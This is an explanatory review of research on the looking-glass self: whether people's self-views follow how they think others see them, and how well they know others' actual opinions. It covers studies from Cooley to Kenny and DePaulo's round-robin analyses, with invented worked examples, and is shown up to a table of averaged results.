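# Do people see themselves as others see them? The evidence on reflected appraisals, and what it predicts for language models

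## The looking-glass hypothesis and what would count as a test of it

According to the looking-glass hypothesis, people's beliefs about what others think of them shape what they think of themselves. The idea goes back more than a century, to the American sociologist Charles Horton Cooley. Since the 1950s, researchers have mostly studied it by asking people to rate themselves and guess how others would rate them, then comparing both answers with the others' actual ratings. The guesses resemble people's self-ratings far more than they resemble the actual ratings, and researchers disagree about why. The disagreement also bears on language models, which describe their own traits and values after training on text full of human opinion about such systems.

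### From Cooley's mirror to a causal chain

In *The Looking-Glass Self*, Cooley (1902) argued that feelings such as pride and shame always involve another person, even if only a vague one. Even a miser gloating over hidden gold is thinking of the people over whom it gives him secret power. Often we imagine how we appear to a particular person, and Cooley divided this kind of self-idea into three elements: imagining how we appear to the other person, imagining how they judge that appearance, and having a feeling about the judgment, "such as pride or mortification".

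Cooley pointed out that the mirror comparison covers only how people imagine they appear to someone else, and leaves out how they imagine that person judges them. People feel pride or shame because of this imagined judgment, so it matters a good deal who the other person is. They are ashamed to seem evasive in front of someone straightforward, or cowardly in front of someone brave. A man will boast to one acquaintance of a sharp business deal that he would be ashamed to admit to another.

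All of this happens in one person's head. The straightforward man need not have noticed any evasiveness, as long as the other person imagines he has. Cooley's account also ends in a feeling, whereas most later research measures a belief, usually on a rating scale. The sharp trader may hold the same opinion of what he did whoever is listening, and differ only in whether he is proud of it. Cooley did link feeling to belief when he remarked that people "always imagine, and in imagining share, the judgments of the other mind". He did not specify how long they continue to share those judgments after the other person leaves.

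George Herbert Mead, a philosopher usually cited alongside Cooley, extended the idea from the view of one person to that of a community. His best-known book, *Mind Self and Society* (1934), was compiled after his death from student notes and unpublished manuscripts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead*. The book uses the example of a baseball team, in which a player can act only by anticipating what everyone else on the field will do. These anticipations form a single organized attitude, which Mead called the generalized other. He thought the self develops in two stages, with a child first adopting the attitudes of particular people and later those of the whole group, including its attitudes toward its common undertakings. If Mead was right, a person's self-view need not match any one acquaintance's opinion, and it would be better to compare it with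 how people on the whole see that person.

Neither man left much guidance on how to test these claims. Kuhn (1964), in *The Reference Group Reconsidered*, observed that "the other" in this tradition is always the other as the actor sees him. Cooley had distinguished a man from the ideas people have about him, and had treated the ideas as the immediate social reality. Kuhn saw little wrong with this as an orientation, but complained that it gave researchers few suggestions for making inner life observable and no procedure for finding out which other people matter. Cooley's own method was for the investigator to imagine what the people under study imagine.

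In 1963 the sociologist John Kinch restated the theory as a set of linked propositions. In his version, what others actually think of a person shapes what that person perceives them to think, which in turn shapes the person's self-view. The self-view then guides behavior, and others' responses to that behavior start the cycle again. The first link was a substantial addition to Cooley's theory because it requires people to be roughly right about how others judge them, whereas Cooley required only that they imagine a judgment. Kenny and DePaulo (1993), in *Do People Know How Others View Them?*, cite Kinch for the assumption that people usually perceive others' opinions of them accurately.

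### The three quantities

A trainee teacher, Nadia, might be rated from 1 to 10 on how clearly she explains things. Her colleague Tom, who sits in on her lessons, would give her a 5 if a researcher asked him in confidence. This is the *actual appraisal*. Nadia believes Tom would give her a 7, which is the *perceived appraisal*. She gives herself an 8, which is her *self-view* on this trait. All her self-views together make up her self-concept.

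Terminology varies across the literature. Psychologists call the perceived appraisal a metaperception. Many sociologists call it a reflected appraisal, a phrase Kuhn quotes from the psychiatrist Harry Stack Sullivan. *Reflected Appraisal through a 21st-Century Looking Glass* (Wallace and Tice, 2012) uses the same phrase for the processes by which these perceptions influence self-views, and describes those processes as part of a cycle in which self-views also influence the perceptions. It is safer to use "perceived appraisal" for Nadia's guess and "reflected appraisal process" for the chain Kinch proposed, from actual appraisal to perceived appraisal to self-view.

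Three numbers from one trainee can't test the hypothesis, so researchers collect them from many people and compute correlations. A correlation ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when people who score high on one measure also tend to score high on the other. It doesn't depend on the overall level of either measure, so if every trainee guessed exactly two points too high, the guesses would still correlate perfectly with the real ratings.

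### A weak claim and a strong one

The term "looking-glass self" covers two claims. The weak claim is that perceived appraisals, meaning what people believe others think of them, affect self-views. If Nadia came to believe that Tom thought her muddled, she would come to see herself as more muddled, whether or not Tom actually thought so. The strong claim is that other people's actual opinions affect self-views through perceived appraisals. This requires that Tom's opinion of Nadia affect what she believes he thinks of her, and that this belief then affect her view of herself.

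Cooley's text commits him only to something like the weak claim, while Kinch's chain is the strong one. The weak claim can be true even if the strong one fails, which can happen in more than one way. Nadia's guesses may have little to do with what Tom thinks. Or Tom's opinion may change her self-view without involving her guesses. If he thinks she is clear, he may steer the keener pupils into her class, and she may then draw her own conclusions from how much better the lessons go. This is a real effect of one person's opinion on another's self-view, but psychologists class it as a self-fulfilling prophecy rather than a looking-glass effect.

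Few researchers dispute the weak claim outright. Wallace and Tice remark that nobody has seriously challenged reflected appraisal when it is defined by people's subjective perceptions of how others see them. They leave open how large a role it plays relative to other social influences, such as comparing oneself with other people. The strong claim matters more, because people learn who they are from what others really think only if that claim is true.

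### Why two of the numbers might match

Suppose a researcher finds that the trainees who think they are clear also believe their colleagues find them clear. The looking-glass interpretation is *internalization*, meaning that the trainees have adopted the opinions they attribute to others.

*Projection* gives the same result, but the influence runs the other way, from people's views of themselves to their beliefs about how others see them. Nadia thinks she explains things well and assumes that anyone watching would agree. Wallace and Tice describe a large body of evidence that people often infer others' views of them from their own self-views, sometimes from nothing else. They note that people do this less when, for instance, the other person is noticeably different from them or that person's opinion is obvious. Kenny and DePaulo went further, concluding that in adults the influence runs mainly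 from self-view to perceived appraisal.

Self-views may also match *actual* appraisals because of *self-verification*, the psychologist William Swann's term for acting so as to bring others' appraisals into line with one's self-view. In an experiment by Swann and Ely that Kenny and DePaulo recount, people talked repeatedly with partners whose view of them conflicted with their own. Over successive conversations, the partners mostly adopted the subjects' views of themselves, except when a confident partner was paired with an unsure subject. People can also bring about a match by spending time with those who already see them as they see themselves. A self-view can also influence others without any effort to persuade them. For example, a trainee who thinks she is clear may speak with more assurance, and Tom may mistake the assurance for clarity. Wallace and Tice use the broader term *self-broadcasting*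 for any influence of a self-view on other people's appraisals.

Another possibility is that Nadia's lessons are in fact clear. She and Tom see the same lessons and test results, so a *shared cause* could bring their ratings together even if neither considered the other's opinion. Nadia's guess about Tom would then be accurate too, whether she read his face or projected her own opinion onto him. Wallace and Tice expect people to guess others' opinions better on attributes tied to visible actions, such as shooting free throws in basketball, than on vaguer ones such as "court awareness". A shared cause is hard to exclude for the same attributes on which agreement is likely to be highest.

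These explanations are compatible. Wallace and Tice describe the process as a cycle, in which a changed self-view alters the person's next guess about what others think, which in turn changes the self-view again. A study can usefully estimate how strong each influence is for a given trait and a given kind of audience.

### What the correlations can and cannot reveal

Some of the explanations leave different traces in the three correlations. Suppose that actual appraisals are linked to self-views only by way of perceived appraisals, that the relations are linear, and that nothing else connects the three. The correlation between the two ends of the chain then equals the product of its links:

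r(actual, self) = r(actual, perceived) × r(perceived, self)

With links of 0.4 and 0.7, the two ends of the chain correlate at the product, 0.28. Trainees' guesses should therefore track their colleagues' real opinions better than the trainees' self-views do. Influence also fades quickly along the chain, since even two fairly strong links leave only a modest connection between Tom's opinion and Nadia's self-view.

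Under pure projection, the self-view links the guesses to the real ratings instead. Suppose self-views and real ratings correlate at 0.4 because both depend on how clear the lessons are. Suppose also that trainees base their guesses only on their self-views, with a correlation of 0.7. The guesses and the real ratings then correlate at only 0.28, so trainees' self-ratings would predict Tom's rating better than their guesses would.

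The comparison is crude, though. The equation won't hold if whichever quantity is in the middle is measured carelessly, and internalization and projection may well operate together. The equation also can't show the direction of influence. If Nadia's self-view shaped what she took Tom to think of her, and that belief changed how she behaved toward him and so what he came to think, the correlations would satisfy the same equation as Kinch's chain, even though every arrow would be reversed.

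### What each research design can separate

Cross-sectional studies, which measure everything once, can show which of the three quantities go together, the pattern that Shrauger and Schoeneman's 1979 review made well known, but not which came first. In round-robin studies, every member of a group rates every other member and guesses the ratings received, so researchers can separate knowing how one generally comes across from knowing what a particular person thinks. Panel studies ask the same people the same questions on several occasions. They can show whether a change in one quantity precedes a change in another, but an unmeasured event may have caused both. Experiments randomly assign people to different feedback, which spreads real ability and prior self-regard evenly across the groups, so they can show that the feedback caused a change in self-view.

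Experiments therefore give the cleanest test of the weak claim, and there are many of them. Wallace and Tice point out that researchers often report a shift in self-ratings only to check that the feedback had its intended effect, while studying some other question. These experiments are a much weaker test of the strong claim. The experimenter states a verdict explicitly and may have invented it, in which case there is no actual appraisal for anyone to perceive. Outside the laboratory, people seldom tell each other such things. They are reluctant to deliver bad news and, as Kenny and DePaulo note, even good news when it is an explicit verdict on someone's personality. Feedback experiments thus skip the step in Kinch's chain that is most in doubt, from what Tom thinks to what Nadia believes he thinks.

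Cooley's remark about whose mind one imagines raises a further complication. If Nadia is told that a panel found her muddled, she might lower her self-rating because the panel's opinion matters to her, or because she takes the verdict as evidence about her lessons, as she would poor exam results. Varying the judge while keeping the verdict the same helps to separate these explanations, but only if the judges differ in how much they matter to her and not in how much they know. The findings that Wallace and Tice collect on this point are mixed. In one study by Sinclair and colleagues, thinking about the opinions of an undesirable partner could move people's self-views away from those opinions. Susan Harter, a developmental psychologist, found that the perceived opinions of parents affect children most, while teenagers and adults respond more to their peers than to their family or closest friends.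 Harter's guess was that people discount the good opinion of those who love them as biased. If so, the effect of an imagined judgment would depend partly on the judge's credibility, and not only on closeness.

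## One-time studies comparing self-views, perceived appraisals and actual appraisals

In 1956 the American sociologists Frank Miyamoto and Sanford Dornbusch collected all three ratings from 195 students in ten groups, including fraternities, sororities and university classes. The students rated themselves and the other members of their group on intelligence, self-confidence, physical attractiveness and likableness, and predicted how those members would rate them. They also said how they thought most people saw them, which gave a rough measure of Mead's generalized other.

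Simply Psychology's *Looking-Glass Self* reports that the students' self-ratings agreed closely with their predictions of what the others thought of them, but only weakly with what the others really thought. The self-ratings agreed even more closely with the students' estimates of how people in general saw them. Miyamoto and Dornbusch took this as support for Cooley and Mead, and it is consistent with their theory. But projection would produce the same extra agreement. A student may have seen a fraternity brother's reactions or heard his remarks, but when he guesses what people in general think of him, he has little to go on except his own opinion of himself.

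Harper (1979) observes in *A Contribution for an Empirically Grounded Symbolic Interactionism* that symbolic interactionism, the school of sociology that grew out of Mead's work, leaned toward qualitative research. A few sociologists nevertheless repeated the comparison outside the lecture hall. In 1960, Leo Reeder, George Donohue and Arturo Biblarz studied military personnel who worked together in small crews. In 1966, Enrico Quarantelli and Joseph Cooper asked several hundred dental students how far they thought of themselves as dentists. Both teams again found that self-views were closer to perceived appraisals than to actual ones.

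Some surveys of the period were able to ask about people who mattered more to the participants because they did not collect those people's actual appraisals. For *Self-Conceptions and the Expectations of Significant Others* (1966), 256 business executives and managers described themselves and what they thought their wife, boss, father and a colleague expected of them. Such data can show whether self-views are related to perceived expectations, but not whether those perceptions are accurate.

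### The 1979 review

In the late 1970s, the psychologists Sidney Shrauger and Thomas Schoeneman reviewed the existing studies in "Through the Looking-Glass Darkly". They found that people's self-views agreed substantially with how they thought others saw them, but not consistently with how others actually saw them. They also found "no clear indication" that feedback in everyday life changes how people evaluate themselves (quoted in May, 1988, *Images of Self, Peers' Perceptions, and Reflexive Self-Images*).

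"No consistent agreement" can mean that there is no connection between what people think of themselves and what others think of them, or that there is a weak one that small studies often miss. If the true correlation is 0.2 and each study has 50 subjects, a study will find a statistically significant result little more than a quarter of the time, so a reviewer who reads many of them will see a few significant results among many nonsignificant ones. Shrauger and Schoeneman described much the same pattern, section by section. Kinch's chain would also produce a weak connection, because influence fades at each link.

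The sociologist Morris Rosenberg surveyed the same field two years later and was more optimistic. In the passage May quotes, Rosenberg judged that people are right about what others think of them more often than not, although they misread it in many cases. Some of this disagreement is about how to judge the same level of accuracy. Wallace and Tice remark that one reader could call 75 percent accuracy impressive and another lousy.

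According to *The Family as a Looking Glass* (1988), earlier researchers on adolescent self-esteem had either collected no data from parents or found very weak correlations when they did. Parents should be a favorable case for the hypothesis, since they know their children well and have years to convey their opinions. One possible reason for the weak correlations is that self-esteem is a person's overall regard for themselves, and a mother's opinion on a narrower point may have little to do with it. The 1988 study therefore used mothers' overall appraisals of their seventh and ninth graders' competence, which were expected to correlate more strongly with self-esteem.

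### Silence and inattention

The weak connection in the data is mostly between what others think of people and what people believe others think of them, partly because others keep their opinions to themselves. Wallace and Tice cite Herbert Blumberg's (1972) finding that people generally avoid telling someone in detail what they think of him or her, especially when the details could hurt. In 1980 the sociologist Richard Felson described such communication barriers as an obstacle to the whole reflected appraisal process. Whether others express or withhold their judgments is also a main topic of Lundgren's review, *Social Feedback and Self-Appraisals* (2004).

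Politeness alone need not weaken the correlation. If Tom and the other colleagues made every verdict sound equally kinder, the best trainees would still hear the best reports. Silence weakens it more. When colleagues praise the clear trainees and say nothing to the muddled ones, a muddled trainee can't tell whether Tom disapproves or just hasn't commented yet. What the trainees hear then no longer reflects differences in the lower half of the scale, so their guesses will track the real opinions less well, however carefully they listen.

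Wallace and Tice also argue that because people customarily voice compliments and withhold criticism, the criticism that gets through has a larger effect, and people can even take neutral remarks as negative. People with low self-esteem are especially prone to read a minor complaint as a general condemnation. People with high self-esteem tend to become *more* confident that others think well of them after a threatening event. Two trainees can therefore hear the same remark from Tom and revise their guesses about what he thinks of them in opposite directions.

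In *Appraisals of Musical Ability in Bar Bands* (1993), Brian O'Connor and Jamie Dyce looked for the weak link between self-views, perceived appraisals and actual appraisals among musicians who played in bar bands. Bandmates suit this question because they regularly hear each other play and have a practical interest in who plays badly. Wallace and Tice cite the study to show that people can have cues to another person's opinion and not use them. They suggest several reasons, including that someone busy making a good impression has less attention left for noticing how others are responding, and that people discount evidence that conflicts with what they expect or would like to hear.

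If the gap between perceived and actual appraisals exists mainly because people don't say what they think of each other, frankness should close it. If inattention and bias matter as much, some of the gap will remain even when people are frank.

### Attributes that are hard to judge

In a 1981 study, Felson compared football players' ratings of themselves with their coaches' ratings of them. The two were almost unrelated on ambiguous attributes, where people have less chance of agreeing than they do on other attributes.

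Coaches have less reason than most people to withhold criticism, so it is hard to attribute this result to politeness. But even a blunt coach may not show players how they are rated on every attribute. A player left on the bench can tell that the coach has doubts about him, but not which of his qualities the coach doubts.

*Self-Other Biases in Judgments of Ambiguous Performance and Corresponding Ability* (2002) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. In the first, someone has to combine many pieces of evidence into a single judgment, or has no evidence at all. In the second, the performance is clear but what it shows about ability is not. Nadia faces both. Her lessons go well on some days and badly on others, and she and Tom may give different weight to a bad Friday afternoon. Even when her pupils do well in a test, the reason may be her explanations or a clever class.

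The football result is a problem for the strong claim in particular. People have most reason to rely on someone else's opinion when they can't easily observe an attribute themselves, and a coach is an expert who has watched the player for months. The strong claim therefore predicts that the coach's opinion would have a large influence on how players see themselves on these attributes, but these were the attributes on which agreement disappeared. Good agreement on visible attributes such as speed would prove little, since player and coach could both have relied on the same stopwatch times. The result is less of a problem for the weak claim, because a player may have misjudged what his coach thinks.

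### Two settings with better agreement

Another study from 1981 found a kind of agreement that Shrauger and Schoeneman had not seen consistently. It was a response to conflicting results from research in which members of a peer group did the rating. In the 1981 study, 178 people described themselves, and then described themselves as they believed significant others would. One significant other of each person also evaluated them. Across 53 personality traits, self-views, perceived appraisals and actual appraisals each showed significant and consistent agreement with the other two.

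In a sample of this size, even a weak correlation of about 0.15 is statistically significant. Still, a consistent result on 53 traits is hard to dismiss, and it suggests that who does the appraising matters. People who are close to someone see more of that person than classmates do, and probably speak more freely. They have also heard that person describe himself or herself for years. A wife who calls her husband shy may have formed that opinion by watching him at parties, or she may have heard him call himself shy, in which case her appraisal came from his self-view.

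May studied small groups whose members could grow closer during the research. Their meetings focused on how they dealt with each other. Members began as strangers or near strangers and had spent about 50 hours together by the end. Twice, they rated themselves and each other on how accepting they were of themselves and of other people, and estimated the ratings they would receive. Perceived appraisals accounted for about twice as much of the variance in self-views as actual appraisals did, and the two kinds of appraisal were significantly related.

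When each kind of appraisal is taken on its own, variance explained is the square of the correlation, so explaining twice the variance corresponds to a correlation only about 1.4 times as high. The usual ordering holds in these groups, but the gap is smaller than the phrase "through the looking-glass darkly" might suggest.

### What three correlations can settle

Most of these studies became known for showing that self-views correlate highly with perceived appraisals and less highly with actual appraisals. The correlation between perceived and actual appraisals is at least as informative. Suppose researchers collect ratings of how clearly trainee teachers teach at two schools, Northside and Southside, both from the trainees and from the colleagues who watch them. The figures in this example are invented.

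| Correlation between | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| trainees' guesses and their self-ratings | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| trainees' self-ratings and colleagues' ratings | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| trainees' guesses and colleagues' ratings | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The first two rows show the classic finding at both schools, but the schools differ in the last row. At Northside, trainees' guesses track their colleagues' ratings better than their self-ratings do, and 0.50 × 0.80 gives exactly the 0.40 in the second row. This means that among Northside trainees who make the same guess, knowing their self-ratings would not help predict what their colleagues really think. The correlation between self-ratings and colleagues' ratings vanishes after controlling for the guesses, which are the perceived appraisals.

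At Southside, the self-view links trainees' guesses to their colleagues' ratings, so the correlation between guesses and ratings is the product of the other two correlations, 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40. Among trainees who rate themselves alike, differences in their guesses are unrelated to their colleagues' opinions of them.

These figures don't show that trainees internalize at Northside or that they project at Southside. Northside's figures fit Kinch's chain and its reverse equally well. They also fit a pattern in which the trainees' guesses about Tom's appraisals affect both their self-views and his actual appraisals. For example, believing that Tom approves of her could make a trainee more confident and also help her relax when he is in the room, so that she teaches better in front of him.

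Southside's figures are no more decisive. Trainees there may assume that their colleagues see them as they see themselves, and their self-views may rest on real skill that their colleagues can also see. Or a trainee may come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that her colleagues find her clear, and think better of herself as a result. She may then teach with a confidence that wins them over. A perceived appraisal would then have shaped her self-view, consistent with the weak claim, even though the correlations place the self-view between the perceived and actual appraisals.

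Researchers who fit path models to such data face the same difficulty. In a path model, the researcher decides which variables influence which, then uses the correlations to estimate how strong each influence is. Robert Schafer and Patricia Keith used one in 1985 to study married couples, partly to rebut Shrauger and Schoeneman. They argued that critics who expected actual and perceived appraisals to have similar effects had misread the theory, since in the theory only the perceived appraisal affects the self-view directly. In their model, the spouse's actual appraisal influenced the self-concept through the perceived appraisal. This matched the Northside pattern, in a relationship where the other person's opinion presumably matters. But Schafer and Keith had measured everything only once, and by May's account they acknowledged that they could only assume the direction of influence.

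George Bohrnstedt and Felson had reached a different result in 1983, when they compared several causal models of children's performance, the children's perceptions of it, and their self-esteem. For schoolwork and athletics, the results favored models in which perceptions affected self-esteem. For popularity, they favored a model in which self-esteem affected perceived popularity, with children who liked themselves assuming that others liked them too. This projection is the opposite of what the looking-glass hypothesis might predict, especially for popularity, the only one of the three attributes that consists entirely of other people's opinions.

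The two papers do not directly contradict each other, because they studied different groups (married couples and schoolchildren) and measured different things (overall self-esteem and self-views on particular traits). The contrast between popularity and schoolwork also fits the football findings. Children get marks for schoolwork and athletes can count their wins, but popularity has no comparable measure, so a child has more room to rely on their own self-view when judging it.

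Comparing directions of influence requires outside information, such as a variable that affects one quantity directly and the others only through it. Exam marks could serve if they affected a child's self-esteem only by changing the child's beliefs about their own ability. They would fail if good marks also pleased the child's parents, and the parents' warmth raised the child's self-esteem directly. Data from a single occasion can't rule this out, so later researchers turned to panel studies.

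### Noise and shared questionnaires

Even deciding which of the three quantities is in the middle requires measuring all of them about equally well. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them rather than slips, passing moods or misreadings of the question. Noise in one measure weakens its correlations with everything else, multiplying them by the square root of its reliability.

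Suppose Northside's figures are the true ones, but the researchers measured the guesses with a single hurried question whose reliability was 0.64. Every correlation that involves the guesses would be multiplied by 0.8. The correlation would be 0.64 between guesses and self-ratings, 0.40 between guesses and colleagues' ratings, and still 0.40 between self-ratings and colleagues' ratings. The guesses would no longer correlate with colleagues' ratings more strongly than the self-ratings do, so the researchers would lose their evidence that the guesses come between colleagues' ratings and self-ratings. If the reliability were 0.49, the correlation between guesses and colleagues' ratings would fall to 0.35, and Northside would begin to look like Southside even though its trainees were the same.

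Noise affects the actual appraisals too. The average of ten classmates' ratings is steadier than any one classmate's rating because individual quirks tend to cancel out. The study of 178 people used one rater per person, so noise would have reduced the agreement it found. But averaging hides differences between raters. Kenny and DePaulo kept those differences by splitting the variance in round-robin ratings into separate parts.

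Another reason self-views correlate more strongly with perceived appraisals than with actual appraisals is that the same person reports both self-views and perceived appraisals, usually on the same scale and within a few minutes. Some people tick high numbers whatever the question, and others like their answers to look consistent. Suppose such a habit accounts for a fifth of the variation in both sets of answers. Two otherwise unrelated answers would then correlate at 0.2, and a true correlation of 0.5 would come out at 0.6. Actual appraisals come from other people with habits of their own, so their correlation with self-views isn't raised in this way.

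Auer (1971) gave an early warning of this kind in *Self-Concept of Academic Ability of West German Eighth-Grade Students*. Perceived evaluations predicted the students' academic self-concepts better than anything else he examined, but he cautioned that the result might be a statistical artifact. Shared habits of answering are unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two correlations, because the gap appears with many kinds of subject and question. But they do mean that the size of the gap on any one questionnaire depends partly on the questionnaire itself.

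### Whose views count, and for whom

A weak correlation with a classmate's rating might show only that the researchers asked the wrong person. Kuhn proposed a demanding standard for the right person, whom he called the "orientational other." *Significant Others of a College Population* (Denzin, 1966) summarizes orientational others as the people to whom someone is most fully committed and from whom they learned their basic vocabulary, including the categories they use to think about themselves and others. Conversation with these people sustains or changes a person's self-conception. Few classmates in a sociology course would meet this standard. Parents surely would, but the very weak correlations in research on adolescents suggest that choosing more important people doesn't solve the problem by itself.

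In 1981, Schoeneman asked students directly how they learn about themselves. *Heuristics, Schemas and Biased Social Judgement* (Nash, 1984) describes the results. When students wrote freely about the best way to learn about themselves, they mentioned self-observation, feedback from others and comparison with others in a ratio of about 7 to 2 to 1. Rankings of the three sources gave the same order. In a follow-up, children aged four to eight also chose self-observation most often as the "very best" source.

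If these answers are accurate, other people's opinions are a secondary influence on the self-concept. But there is good reason to doubt them, because people are bad at identifying what caused their beliefs, and the categories overlap. In Nash's example of self-observation, someone concludes that she is friendly because she can see that she has many friends, so her evidence is that other people like her.

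Schoeneman suspected that students were choosing the answer that sounded best. In another study, he asked students to choose the best source of self-knowledge under four different instructions. The table shows the percentage who chose each source.

| Instruction | Self-observation | Feedback | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer truthfully | 52 | 39 | 9 |
| Appear in the best light | 51 | 35 | 14 |
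| Appear in the worst light | 24 | 25 | 51 |
| Answer as other students would | 21 | 34 | 40 |

The truthful answers are almost the same as the flattering ones. That doesn't prove anyone was dishonest, since a student may sincerely rely on self-observation and also think it admirable. But the students expected other students' answers to closely resemble the unflattering ones, and they can't all be more self-reliant than their peers. Feedback made up 39 percent of the truthful choices, a much larger share than in the free responses, so the 7 to 2 to 1 ratio depends partly on how Schoeneman asked the question.

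Nash then tested whether some sources of self-knowledge have better reputations than others. His subjects read short stories in which characters learned something good or bad about themselves, then rated the characters. They thought best of characters who had observed themselves, less of those who had asked for feedback, and least of those who had compared themselves with others. They rated characters who received feedback without asking for it much lower than Nash had predicted. People who admit to learning from others' opinions therefore risk looking weak, which gives them a reason to underreport the influence. Subjects high in social anxiety, however, ranked the sources in nearly the opposite order.

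Constantine Sedikides and John Skowronski also found, in 1995, that self-reflection ranked first. Wallace and Tice report that comparison with others ranked above reflected appraisal in that study, whereas Schoeneman's students had ranked feedback above comparison. The two orders are hard to reconcile without knowing whether people count only explicit remarks, such as compliments, as feedback or also include their suspicions about what others think. A survey of this sort can show little more than which sources people believe matter most, and Sedikides and Skowronski themselves wrote of the *perceived* primacy of self-reflection. Wallace and Tice add that both studies predate mobile phones and social networking sites. They suspect that people now check what others have said to them during some of the time they once spent reflecting, but they don't measure the change.

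Harter found that peers' views matter more than parents' by the teenage years, which might help explain why parents' ratings were so weakly related to adolescents' self-esteem. But she measured perceived appraisals, so her results can't show whether teenagers know what their peers actually think.

Some people, at any age, also respond more than others to what they believe others think of them. Wallace and Tice list studies in which perceived appraisals had more influence on people with low self-esteem, a record of low achievement or a stigmatized characteristic. A correlation for a whole sample averages over these people and those who hardly care what others think.

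Eunkook Suh concluded in 2007 that East Asians' self-views depend more on how they think others appraise them than Westerners' self-views do. Schoeneman had connected his students' preference for self-observation with the American values of independence and self-reliance, so the ranking he found may not hold in other cultures. In an experiment that Wallace and Tice describe, the presence of a mirror made North Americans more self-aware but had no such effect on Japanese participants. Wallace and Tice take this to mean that North Americans are less used to considering how they appear to others.

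Suh's conclusion concerns the link from perceived appraisal to self-view. The earlier link, from actual to perceived appraisal, may also differ between cultures. Boaz Keysar and Shali Wu found in 2007 that Chinese participants were much better than Americans at taking another person's perspective. People in East Asian cultures also place more confidence in other people's ability to judge them. If they read others' opinions more accurately and give them more weight, both links in Kinch's chain should be stronger in those cultures, and self-views should match actual appraisals better than they did among Miyamoto and Dornbusch's fraternity members. If only the second link were stronger, self-views would match perceived appraisals more closely, but those perceptions could still be wrong.

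## Round-robin studies of whether people know how others see them

Suppose Nadia correctly guesses that Tom finds her lessons clear. She may have noticed how Tom in particular responds to them. Or she may know only that most people find them clear, and Tom happens to agree. Or Tom may find everyone's lessons clear, so her guess is right for reasons that have nothing to do with how he sees her in particular. A study can't separate these possibilities if it has only one rater per person or averages all the raters together.

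In 1984 David Kenny and L. La Voie set out the *social relations model*, a method that calls for a round-robin design. Many researchers still don't use one. Tsankova and Tair (2021), in *Meta-Accuracy of Very First Impressions*, reviewed 20 articles and found that half relied mainly on a single overall measure of accuracy.

### Splitting a rating into parts

Kenny (2020), in *The Atomic Structure of Interpersonal Perception*, explains the model as a sum. When Tom rates Nadia, his rating has four parts:

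Tom's rating of Nadia = group average + Tom's actor effect + Nadia's partner effect + relationship effect

The *actor effect* is how far Tom's ratings of people in general lie above or below the average. A harsh rater has a negative one. The *partner effect* is how far people in general rate Nadia above or below the average. The *relationship effect* is what remains, Tom's particular view of Nadia once his harshness and her reputation are taken out. (Kenny's later work calls the first two the perceiver and target effects.)

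People's guesses about how others see them can be split into the same three effects, but the effects have different meanings. When Nadia guesses what Tom thinks of her, she is the actor and Tom is the partner. Her actor effect is how she thinks people generally see her. Tom's partner effect is how favorably people think he sees them. The relationship effect is how much Nadia's guess about Tom's view of her differs from what those two effects predict.

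Kenny and DePaulo define two kinds of accuracy by pairing these parts:

- *Generalized meta-accuracy* is the correlation, across people, between the partner effect in the ratings and the actor effect in the guesses. It is high if the people whom others rate highly are also those who think others rate them highly.
- *Dyadic meta-accuracy* is the correlation, across pairs, between the relationship effect in the ratings and the relationship effect in the guesses. It is high if people know who in particular thinks better or worse of them than the rest do.

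The looking-glass hypothesis requires people to know only their overall reputation if the influence comes from Mead's generalized other. If it comes from one important person, such as a coach or a spouse, and that person's opinion is unusual, people need dyadic accuracy, which means knowing how that particular person sees them.

### A group of four

Two more trainees, Grace and Omar, join Nadia and Tom. All four rate each other's clarity from 1 to 10. The figures are invented.

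| Rater | Nadia | Tom | Grace | Omar | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | – | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 |
| Tom | 5 | – | 6 | 4 | 5.00 |
| Grace | 8 | 7 | – | 6 | 7.00 |
| Omar | 8 | 6 | 5 | – | 6.33 |
| Average received | 7.00 | 6.33 | 5.67 | 5.00 | 6.00 |

The averages in the margins are slightly misleading, because nobody rates themselves. Nadia looks a little harsh, with an average of 5.67, but only because she is the clearest of the four and never gets to rate the clearest person. In a group of four, the correction for this is:

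actor effect = 9/8 × average given + 3/8 × average received − 3/2 × group average

The formula for the partner effect swaps the first two averages. With this correction, the actor effects are zero for Nadia and Omar, −1 for Tom and +1 for Grace. The partner effects are +1 for Nadia, zero for Tom and Grace, and −1 for Omar. Tom's 5 for Nadia is then the overall average of 6, minus 1 because he is a harsh rater, plus 1 because she has a good reputation, and minus 1 because he has a reservation about her that the others don't share.

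Next, each of them guesses the ratings they received.

| Person guessing | Nadia's rating | Tom's rating | Grace's rating | Omar's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | – | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Tom | 7 | – | 8 | 6 |
| Grace | 5 | 5 | – | 5 |
| Omar | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |

Nadia and Tom think people see them as clear, and Grace and Omar think the opposite, so the actor effects in the guesses are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Generalized meta-accuracy is the correlation between these effects and the partner effects in the ratings (+1, 0, 0 and −1), which is 0.71. Nadia and Omar are right about their reputations, while Tom overrates his and Grace underrates hers.

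The dyadic meta-accuracy is only 0.25. Nadia senses that Omar thinks especially well of her, but misses Tom's reservation about her. Tom believes that Grace especially admires him and that Omar is critical of him, but both rate him as their general habits and his reputation would suggest. Grace and Omar don't distinguish between the others.

Four people are far too few for reliable estimates, so researchers pool many groups. They also have to subtract noise. With only three ratings behind each average, Tom's particular opinions of Nadia and Grace would not usually cancel as neatly as they do here, and part of what looks like harshness would be chance. A relationship effect based on one rating also can't be distinguished from random error. To separate them, researchers need the same pair to rate each other at least twice, or on several similar scales.

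### Eight studies and 569 students

Kenny and DePaulo gathered eight studies with suitable designs, covering 569 undergraduates in total. In two of the studies, the students already lived together. In one, members of five fraternities and sororities ranked each other on traits such as humor and intelligence. In the other, dormitory groups of four, who had known each other for 14 months on average, rated each other on five traits. A third study followed 48 students in shared housing through their first eight weeks and measured only liking.

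The other five studies brought strangers together. In one, women got acquainted in ten-minute conversations, and in another, women worked on tasks in pairs. In a third, men and women went on mock dates in an imaginary restaurant. In a fourth, groups of six to eight discussed a set of problems for 20 minutes. In the fifth, which Kenny and DePaulo ran themselves, students took turns interviewing each other for a post as resident adviser.

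| Average across studies | Traits | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance in ratings due to the rater | 26% | 26% |
| Share of variance in ratings due to the person rated | 29% | 14% |
| Share of variance in guesses due to the person guessing | 55% | 55% |
| Generalized meta-accuracy | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Dyadic meta-accuracy | 0.13 | 0.18 |

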